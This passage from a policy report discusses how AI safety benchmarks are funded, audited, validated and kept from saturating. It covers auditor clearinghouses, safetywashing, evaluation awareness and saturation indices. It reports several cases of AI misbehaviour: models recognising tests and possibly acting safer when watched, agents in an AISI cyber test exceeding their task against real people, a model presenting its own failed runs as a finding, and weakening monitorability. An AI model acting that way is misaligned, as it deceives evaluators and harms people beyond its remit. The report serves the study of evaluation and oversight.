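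The same investors compare Vals AI to the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because companies that issue bonds pay those agencies to rate them, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Having several agencies didn't help, because an issuer could switch to a more generous one. Andreessen Horowitz also has a stake in Arena (Midha, 2025, *Investing in LMArena*), so two of the best-known commercial evaluators share an investor. The firm has also backed AI developers, including xAI and Mistral.

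Customers also determine what these companies measure. A bank will pay to learn which model reads contracts best. Few buyers need to know whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and the developer that does need to know may not want the answer published. Vals AI has done some work of wider public value, including a test of whether models give correct answers about food benefits and a new cybersecurity benchmark. But when nobody buys such tests, profits from other work have to fund them, and investors who paid for fast growth may lose patience with that.

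| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who sees the items | Who controls publication | What a payer can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant from one company | The company sets topics and picks proposals | The makers, and often the company's staff | Depends on the contract | Refuse to fund the next version |
| Industry consortium | Members, through committees | The consortium; members see practice items | The consortium | Leave, or press for a milder test |
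| Investor-backed evaluator | The evaluator, guided by demand | The evaluator; customers may license similar items | The evaluator, for its public rankings | Stop buying |
| Pooled fees | An administrator, under agreed rules | The evaluator it selects | The agreed rules | Leave, if membership is voluntary |

A payer can withdraw its money under all four arrangements. Pooled fees reduce that threat the most, because no evaluator depends on a single company, but someone still has to decide which evaluator tests which company.

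### A clearinghouse for auditors

Garcia and Siegel Singh want a federal clearinghouse to make that decision. It would accredit audit firms against minimum standards and oversee them. AI companies that opted in would pay a fee, which would support the accredited auditors and help new firms enter the market. The clearinghouse, not the company, would assign an auditor to each audit.

They prefer private auditors to a government testing agency partly because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise. They therefore think Congress should give agencies the narrower job of supervising private firms.

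Suppose a developer plans to release a model in June and has joined the scheme. In January it pays a fee of $3 million to the clearinghouse, which has accredited five audit firms. One of them belongs partly to a competitor of the developer and another advised the developer last year, so the clearinghouse rules both out and draws one of the other three by lot. The auditor spends ten weeks examining the developer's test records and security and rerunning some of its safety tests. It finds that the developer tested the model's help with cyberattacks under a tight computing limit, which probably made the model look weaker than it is. The auditor reports this, and the clearinghouse pays it the same amount as for a clean report. (The numbers and the lottery are illustrative.)

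If the developer had hired the auditor, the auditor would have had to consider whether it would be hired again next year. Suppose each audit earns the firm a profit of $1 million, and a harsh report cuts its chance of getting the next contract from 90% to 40%. An honest but harsh report would then cost the firm $500,000 on average. When auditors are assigned by lot, the firm has a one-in-three chance of auditing this developer next year, whatever it writes.

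That protection depends on the clearinghouse's own finances. If six developers each pay $3 million and one threatens to leave after a bad report, the clearinghouse stands to lose a sixth of its income. It may then start to favor gentler auditors when it renews their accreditation. Because the scheme is optional, the pressure that neutral assignment removes from the auditor can fall on the clearinghouse instead.

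Companies may also never join. The most likely to volunteer are those that expect to do well, as with NIST's voluntary leaderboard. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a competing voluntary plan, in which the government sets safety standards and licensed organisations check whether AI systems meet them. Companies would join to get a trusted seal and "legal clarity". A legal benefit could attract companies with middling records as well as the best ones, and the clearinghouse could offer one too. But Fathom's verifiers would compete in a marketplace, so a company could look for the most lenient one unless somebody else assigned its verifier.

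A government that wanted full coverage could make the fee compulsory for frontier developers, or refuse to buy models from companies outside the scheme. Either measure would also stop companies from threatening to leave. But if politicians can pressure a federal testing agency, as Garcia and Siegel Singh argue, they can also pressure a federal clearinghouse to accredit friendly auditors, and neither measure would prevent that. Publishing the accreditation criteria and drawing auditors by lot in public would make such pressure harder to hide.

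### Auditors under the White House Accord

The Federation published the memo on September 28, 2026, and the White House signed its Accord with AI companies the next day. Under the Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. At least for now, this answers the worry that no company would volunteer. But the companies choose and hire their own auditors, so, as in the example above, an auditor has a reason to think about next year's contract.

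The deadlines are also in an odd order. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the companies have to hire auditors. Each company will therefore choose an auditor before anyone knows exactly what the auditor should check.

People who sell audits have complained about the lack of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market protects firms that do the work properly from being undercut by those that don't. Schellman offers accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring them, but the argument is sound. If a careful audit takes ten weeks and a superficial one takes two, and both count equally towards the commitment, the superficial firm can charge a fifth of the price.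 Accreditation would stop the worst of this, but a company could still choose the most lenient accredited firm, which is why Garcia and Siegel Singh combine accreditation with neutral assignment.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than the public. After an accident, a company could point to a weak audit as proof that it had been careful, which would leave it better off than if it had never been audited.

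### What the auditors would test with

An auditor that the company can't influence still needs good tests. Major AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators see their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the results are useful. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.

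Suppose an auditor gets the same access as a company's own staff and uses it to run a well-known biology benchmark on an unreleased model. The model scores 96%, as did its two predecessors. The auditor has learned almost nothing about whether the new model is more dangerous, because the benchmark was already saturated. The access would help in other ways, such as letting the auditor read the company's internal test results, but those would be no more informative if the company relied on the same benchmark.

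Neither the clearinghouse nor the Accord would automatically fix this, because auditing developers and maintaining benchmarks are different jobs. An audit firm checks whether a developer did what it promised and whether its evidence supports its claims. The firm has little reason to spend $1 million on new biology questions, because they would be a public good that every competing firm could use. Accreditation rules could make things worse if they listed approved benchmarks and nobody updated the list.

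A fee on developers could pay for both jobs if its rules set aside a share for upkeep. The estimate for maintaining all five TELOS benchmarks was $7.5 million a year, or $1.25 million for each of the six companies. To keep λ low, the companies should have no vote on which benchmarks get the money or which questions go into them. They could still report faulty questions, since they run the tests more often than anyone else, but someone outside the companies should decide which ones to remove.

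## The case against relying on benchmark scores as evidence of safety

A fee on developers could pay to maintain benchmarks, but a well-maintained test can still be poor evidence that a model is safe. Sceptics therefore want regulators and companies to rely less on scores and to spend some of the money elsewhere. They argue that many tests don't measure what their names suggest, that some safety scores mostly reflect general ability, that people use models in ways no test reproduces, and that models can often detect when they are being tested. Maintenance alone wouldn't solve these problems, because new questions can have all the same faults as the old ones.

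### Tests that don't measure what they name

The Oxford Internet Institute's review is the largest study of construct validity in this field. Its team used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 conference papers to 2,189. A small language model screened out most of these, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers based on it.

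About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Including the papers that gave no definition, about 59% of the benchmarks lacked an agreed definition of what they measured. "Harmlessness" is a typical case. One developer may take it to mean refusing dangerous requests and another to mean avoiding offence, and both can report high scores for models that behave quite differently.

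Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their test measured the right thing, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In 39% of cases, the makers chose at least some items because they were easy to obtain. The review gives the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Examiners pick numbers that make the arithmetic simple, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

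These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out tests that companies release without peer review, including some that developers use as safety evidence.

Criticism of benchmarks comes from many fields. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) gathers about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the limits of benchmarking. More than half dated from 2023 or later. The researchers started with well-cited critiques and followed the references and citations from computer science and cybersecurity to economics and ethnography. They work at the European Commission's research centre and have a practical interest in the question because the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks. They sorted the complaints into nine groups,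 covering problems such as poor documentation and tests that run once, on text alone, although people use models repeatedly and alongside other software. However, a collection of critiques can't show how common these faults are.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity more directly. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and their rankings should agree less with those from benchmarks of something else. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems. Among the other 48, capability tests with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but safety tests with the same label often didn't. Some pairs labelled as tests of bias, and some labelled as tests of refusal, produced unrelated or even opposite rankings.

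When Desai and colleagues estimated the effects of scoring format and subject together, sharing a format increased agreement between two benchmarks about twice as much as sharing a subject did.

A benchmark's label can mislead, as with BBQ, a widely used bias test. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. Accuracy on BBQ turned out to rank models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model, so a buyer may mistake better reasoning for less prejudice.

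Defenders of benchmarks can reply that disagreement between tests isn't always a fault. The Apgar score for newborns adds up five signs that needn't move together, and a model could likewise be fair in hiring decisions but prone to ethnic jokes. For this reason, Desai and colleagues don't treat weak correlations as proof of bad construction. They also found one clear success in over-refusal benchmarks, which researchers created to catch models that turn down harmless requests. These ranked models in roughly the reverse order of the refusal benchmarks, as their designers would have hoped.

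Checking a benchmark's validity also costs little compared with building one. The whole study used about 1,050 hours on a high-end AI chip, which would cost roughly $3,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, plus staff time. The team published its data, so the maker of a new benchmark could run some of the same models on it and see which existing tests it resembles. A funder planning to spend $5 million on a benchmark, as TELOS would, could reasonably require this check first.

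### Safety scores that follow general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. Safetywashing means presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. If there were only two benchmarks and their scores tended to rise together, each would get a weight of about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would get 1.42. With the 12 real benchmarks, the weighted sum accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. They called it the capabilities score.

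Next, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer. They compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two lists rank five models identically except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ (rho) is 0.9. A ρ of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

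Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them at least that strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
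| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
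| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no extra safety work and report a better score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral problem, and a model could pass such a test and still behave badly. On the tests of behaviour in the lower half of the table, more capable models tended to do worse.

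Sometimes a different formula fixes the problem. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, on which lower is better. But this score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term, p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers the model gets right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, while another is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.21. The second model's score is more than four times worse only because it gets fewer answers right. Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

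Later work mostly supports the 2024 result. In the larger study by Desai and colleagues, scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with scores on other tests of the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models tended to score worse. The overall pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

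Hazard measures are still useful despite these limits. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and its scores follow capability closely because more capable models know more of it. A regulator who wants to know whether a new model could help a terrorist needs that information, so the correlation with ability is no reason to discard the test. Ren and colleagues agree that such tests are not prone to safetywashing.

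A correlation across models also can't show what caused an improvement. The companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, in which case capability and safety scores would rise together even if safety training caused all of the safety improvement. Testing one model before and after safety training would separate the two effects. But Ren and colleagues report that rules about how to use a benchmark tend to lapse once it becomes popular. Google DeepMind, for example, presented results from one part of BBQ as a safety result, though BBQ's creators had included that part only as a comparison.

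The argument is therefore strongest against using scores such as TruthfulQA's to show that a developer has worked hard on safety. It also gives funders a reason to be selective, because paying to maintain a separate test adds little if the test ranks models almost exactly as a capability index does. Jailbreak and sycophancy tests are a better use of the money, because nobody can infer a good result on them from a model's general ability.

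### Where real use departs from the test

Even a valid test covers only the situations its makers thought of. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that static benchmarks are poorly suited to predicting how deployed systems behave. People use chatbots in ways nobody planned, the same question can produce different answers, and some risks, such as an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, develop over months. According to a survey they cite, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 accounted for how people interact with the system.

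For example, a misinformation benchmark can check whether a model's answers are true, but not whether people believe the false ones or how far those spread. Measuring belief requires experiments with people, and measuring spread requires studying the platforms where people share the answers. A model could give fewer false answers and still do more damage overall if the remaining ones became more persuasive.

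Epoch AI has measured how far benchmark results can diverge from performance on practical work, using tasks its own staff do, such as designing charts and planning research projects. It grades models against the standard it expects of employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 65%. Their scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, were also close, at 164 for Fable and 166 for Astra (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), so at that point the index was a good guide to how the two models compared on Epoch's tasks.

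A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors of both leaders, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index again, but Fable scored 17 points higher on Epoch's work tasks. An employer who had looked only at the index would have treated them as interchangeable.

Most benchmarks can't detect some of the failures. In the October study, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A multiple-choice test doesn't involve setting up an experiment, so it can't show whether a model would notice that it had set one up badly.

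The Epoch studies concern ability rather than safety, and they cover one small organisation whose staff wrote the grading standards. Another employer might have found a smaller gap or the opposite order. But the result matters for risk thresholds because, if two models with equal benchmark scores can differ this much in practice, they may also differ in how much they would help an attacker.

The studies also support improving benchmarks as much as using fewer of them. Epoch's set of work tasks, which Epoch lists among its own benchmarks, has fixed assignments and a scoring rule. Realistic tasks make a benchmark more informative, but like those in other benchmarks, they have to be replaced as models improve. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

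RealToxicityPrompts shows what can happen when a benchmark isn't maintained. It gives a model the opening of a sentence, and a program rates how toxic the model's continuation is. By 2023 its scores no longer distinguished several versions of GPT, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), but researchers still used it widely after 2024. Branford and Kraft add that it is still part of larger evaluation suites and relies on Perspective, an automatic rating service that is due to close. Someone will then have to replace Perspective, and new scores may not be comparable with old ones.

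A toxicity test that no longer separates models can still catch a regression, because a new model that scored badly on it would deserve a closer look. But a good score is very weak evidence about how a chatbot would treat an angry teenager over a long conversation. The paper on item-level data proposes a partial remedy: publishing every model's answer to every question along with the total score. Maintainers could then see which questions still separate models and replace the rest. To show that this is practical, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million such answers.

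### Models that recognise a test

The arguments so far assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, puts this in doubt. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one model the institute tested before release considered, in nearly all cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

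Recognition alone doesn't prove that the model behaved differently. A driver who notices a speed camera may already have been within the limit. What matters is the difference between two rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 95% of the time, the evaluator will observe a rate of

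0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

If real users' requests rarely look like tests, the rate after release will be close to 10%, about seven times what the evaluator saw. If the model's rate is 1% whether or not a request looks like a test, the test result is accurate.

Finding out which case applies is difficult. An evaluator could look only at the runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but in 1,000 runs that would leave about 50. Even if none of the 50 contained harmful help, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The 50 runs might also involve milder requests than the rest, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A better experiment would give the model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, assigned at random, and compare its behaviour. That requires tasks realistic enough to pass for ordinary use. They are expensive to write, and writing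 them gets harder as models get better at spotting artificial ones.

Evaluation awareness weakens good results as evidence much more than bad ones. A model that refuses every dangerous request when it detects signs of a test may not refuse them elsewhere. If it helps with such a request despite those signs, there is no obvious reason to expect it to behave better outside testing.

### What sceptics would fund instead

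Weidinger and colleagues look to medicine and transport, where regulators keep collecting evidence after a product goes on sale. In the United States, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected vaccine side effects to a public database. Those reports helped researchers discover that Covid-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation. Officials then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

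Rare harms are the best reason to copy this system. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every 20,000 conversations. A benchmark of 1,000 realistic conversations would miss the problem about 95% of the time. If the chatbot held a million conversations a day, it would give such advice about 50 times daily. No affordable benchmark would be large enough to catch many faults this rare, but user reports might catch them.

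AISI's experience shows how incident reporting can work for AI, and how other testers can learn from it in ways they couldn't from a benchmark score. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted the agents' internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By October it could resume most of the work.

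But incident reports are hard to turn into rates. If one chatbot attracts 40 complaints and another attracts 10, the first may be more dangerous, or it may have ten times as many users. Only the developers have the usage figures needed to calculate the rates. Some of the evidence sceptics want already exists inside companies, in the user logs and feedback that Li and colleagues' industry interviewees relied on. Money won't get that evidence to outsiders unless companies also have a legal duty to share it.

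Field studies give clearer evidence because researchers can count both the harms and the uses. A hospital group could give a chatbot to the nurses on half of its wards and compare medication errors over six months, but the developer might replace the model twice before the results appeared. Such a study would be most useful for learning which kinds of mistake matter in practice. Benchmark makers could then write test items about those mistakes, as Weidinger and colleagues suggest in discussing working code that users misunderstand.

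Monitoring after release is faster. Companies now commonly use one AI model to review another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works, and to block harmful steps. AISI thinks this kind of oversight is increasingly important because developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Moving money from benchmarks to monitoring would therefore fund a tool with its own reliability problems.

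All three alternatives are also limited because they find most harms only after people have started using the model. This may be acceptable for bad advice about a diet, but it would be far too late for a model that had helped someone release a dangerous pathogen. Weidinger and colleagues recognise this and want tests before release as well, just as drug companies must complete laboratory work before giving a new drug to patients.

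Defenders of benchmarks can accept much of the sceptics' case and still answer that a benchmark can reveal danger even if it can't prove safety. Suppose that one in five new models is dangerous in some particular way. A flawed test catches half of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. If a model fails, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 20% to 86%. If it passes, the chance falls only to 11%. The same test is thus good grounds for delaying a release and poor grounds for approving one. (The numbers are illustrative, and a test that often flags safe models would be much less useful.)

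Critics have not found a replacement for benchmarks that works before release. Branford and Kraft, who are among the harshest, accept that benchmarks persist partly because there is no better alternative so far. A regulator could take both sides seriously by treating good and bad scores differently. After a bad score, the developer would have to add safeguards or explain the result with further evidence. A good score would only allow the model to move to the next stage, such as a limited release with monitoring and a duty to report incidents. Under that rule, the benchmarks most worth maintaining would be those on which a bad result could still stop a release.

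## How quickly benchmarks saturate, and what slows it

A bad score can stop a release only if the test is still hard enough to produce one, so the cost of maintaining such tests depends on how quickly models learn to do well on them. If a benchmark stays useful for five years, a foundation can fund it with a single grant, and a government can buy it through an ordinary contract. If it lasts only eight months, it stops being useful before a two-year grant ends, and a government would have to keep paying for replacements. Constant replacement would strengthen the case for charging companies, which can best afford it, but also the sceptics' case for spending the money elsewhere.

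### An index of saturation

The fullest evidence comes from Akhtar and Reuel, whose team reviewed 61 documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other major developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. The documents cited 190 benchmarks. The team kept those that did not use images, appeared in at least five documents, and had clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. It then added a few from highly cited papers and targeted searches, partly to include enough multilingual tests. The final 60 were between one month and nine and a half years old. The team recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions.

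The team's index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise in their scores. If a test has n questions and a model gets a share s of them right, the noise (the standard error) is

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

The usual formula divides by n. This one divides by √n, which the team calls the effective size, so a test of 2,500 questions counts as if it had 50. The rest follows from the two scores:

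SE of the difference = √( SE(best)² + SE(fifth)² )

R = (best score − fifth score) / SE of the difference

index = exp(−R²)

If the top five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. The team classed an index of 0.7 or more as high and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

Suppose the best model scores 93% on a test of 2,500 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. The two values of s(1 − s) are 0.0651 and 0.09. Dividing their sum by 50 gives 0.0031, and the square root of that is about 0.056, or 5.6 points of noise. The gap between the scores is 3 points, so R is about 0.54 and the index is about 0.75, which counts as "high" saturation. Dividing by the full 2,500 instead reduces the noise to 0.8 points and raises R to 3.8, so the index is practically zero and the same scores count as "very low" saturation.

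Akhtar and Reuel used the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With full sizes, the largest tests would have looked unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. The usual formula can also understate the uncertainty, since it ignores faulty questions and differences in test settings. Repairs to Terminal-Bench, for example, changed one agent's score by more than 10 points. But taking the square root is a very large reduction. By the usual formula, about 660 questions are enough to tell 93% from 90% with 95% confidence. With the square root, it would take about 440,000.

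The team tested how much its choices mattered:

| Change to the index | Rank correlation with the original index | Benchmarks staying in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the best model with the third-best | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Ignore the number of questions | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Use the full number of questions | 0.92 | 18.3% |

With full test sizes, the order of the benchmarks barely changes, but only 11 of the 60 stay in the same one of five categories. The team says most of the others moved to a neighbouring category. It is therefore fairly safe to say that MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems (index 0.92), is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam (0.22). The claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated is much less secure, because it depends on the categories.

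A high index also doesn't mean that scores are near the maximum. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, had an index of 0.99 although the best models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and Reuel see this as stagnation, which a better generation of models might end. A funder that replaced all 29 benchmarks would probably throw away some that still had years of use left.

### What predicts saturation

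Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included all the properties, age and test size had the most consistent effects. The regression fitted the data closely, but with so many properties and only 60 benchmarks, a close fit is weak evidence that it would accurately predict saturation in new benchmarks.

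For a funder, the figure for young benchmarks matters more than the trend. If 43% of benchmarks saturated by the age of two and the rate held steady, about 75% would be saturated by the age of five. The study found far fewer in its oldest group, probably because it chose benchmarks with current leaderboards. That would exclude tests everyone had abandoned, so the old tests in the sample are mostly those still in use. Following every benchmark from its launch would probably show faster saturation.

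Larger tests had lower indices, partly because the formula itself lowers the index as the number of questions grows. In the example above, quadrupling the test to 10,000 questions would cut the index from 0.75 to 0.56 even if both models' scores stayed the same. More questions help separate models with similar scores, but the study can't show that they also keep a test hard for longer.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, including the ARC-AGI puzzles, had resisted saturation despite long exposure. This fits the argument for paying experts, but the evidence is only suggestive, because the tests written by online crowdworkers were older on average and expert authorship had no consistent effect in the regression.

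Several other features meant to slow saturation made no clear difference. Open-ended tests were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and private tests about as saturated as public ones, although the sample had only four private tests. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Popularity also made little difference after adjusting for age. A funder therefore can't expect a longer-lasting test just by asking for written answers or more languages.

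The team also found documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. The faulty benchmarks were more saturated than the rest, but they were also older, which gave people more time to find the faults. Akhtar and Reuel regard saturation of a faulty benchmark as the worst case, because it makes people believe they have settled a question about what models can do when they haven't.

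### How fast recent scores have risen

The study's data end in 2025, and scores have climbed quickly since. When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2.

ARC-AGI tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, and its second and third versions both saturated quickly. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. Astra scored 100% on it eight months later.

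The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

| Benchmark | Early score | Score in November 2026 | Time between | Conditions of the later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 74.2% | 22 months | With tools |
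| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | 95.8% | 18 months | Verified by ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% | 100% | 8 months | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models; 70.3% on the standard one |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% | 13 months | High effort |

Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from the use of tools, since the models of early 2025 were tested without them. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 are close to the maximum, but the Remote Labor Index still separates the leading models well. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high on it as the models just below.

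The makers of these famous tests designed them to be too hard for the models of the day, so they may not represent benchmarks in general. Their useful lives are also shorter than the dates suggest, because a new test can be too hard to rank models at first. ARC-AGI-3, for example, couldn't rank frontier models while they all scored under 1%.

If a benchmark needs complete replacement every 18 months, its yearly upkeep is two thirds of what it cost to build. For a $5 million TELOS benchmark, that is about $3.3 million a year, more than twice the $1.5 million implied by 30% annual depreciation.

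Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs benchmarks, combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because models had saturated it. Akhtar and Reuel's formula already gives the test a saturation score of about 0.8 on results from 2025, when the top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index. At least seven of its nine tests had been added or changed since the start of September. The firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists 14 "legacy" evaluations, though several are older versions of tests the firm still runs.

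### Repairing a benchmark

Humanity's Last Exam is now on that legacy list. HLE-Diamond, a refined version from the exam's original makers, has replaced it in the index. It has 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs it once per model, without tools, and uses a language model to check the written answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%.

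By the saturation formula, those top three scores give an index of about 0.64, and adding the fourth- and fifth-best models could only lower it. HLE-Diamond therefore still separates the leaders to some extent. Producing it didn't require commissioning a whole new exam, but the revision has drawbacks. With 1,000 questions instead of 2,500, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 4.1 points, so the gap between Opus and Astra falls just short of conventional significance, whereas a gap of that size would have been clear on 2,500 questions. The questions are also public, so the new version is as exposed to leaks as the old one.

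Reporting the reasoning and knowledge scores separately recovers some of the lost precision. Opus and Astra both got 78% on reasoning, but Opus got 58% on knowledge and Astra got 50%. That 8-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about 6 points, even with only 500 questions. The reasoning scores don't help a buyer choose between the two models, and averaging them in hides the difference in knowledge. Akhtar and Reuel recommend reporting scores by subskill for this reason, and doing so costs almost nothing.

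An even cheaper fix is to drop the questions that models have already solved. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven frontier models had answered correctly in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both would still get all 30 easy questions right, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full set. Removing those questions widens the gap from 6 points to 11, but Astra is ahead by the same four or five questions, so the ranking is no more certain. The benefit is that the shorter test costs about 40% less to run.

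Any repair also makes it harder to follow progress over time. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download now or after a planned release) was 3 points behind the leader in the previous version of the Intelligence Index and 12 points behind in version 5. An official who tracked only that gap might conclude that open models had suddenly fallen further behind, when the main change may have been the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis had delayed updates to keep the index stable during several major model launches, and it now publishes a separate Progress Index that puts models from different periods on one scale. The firm also revised AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, by removing saturated questions, adding new ones and correcting faulty ones, but scores fell by only 2 points on average.

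### What each remedy costs

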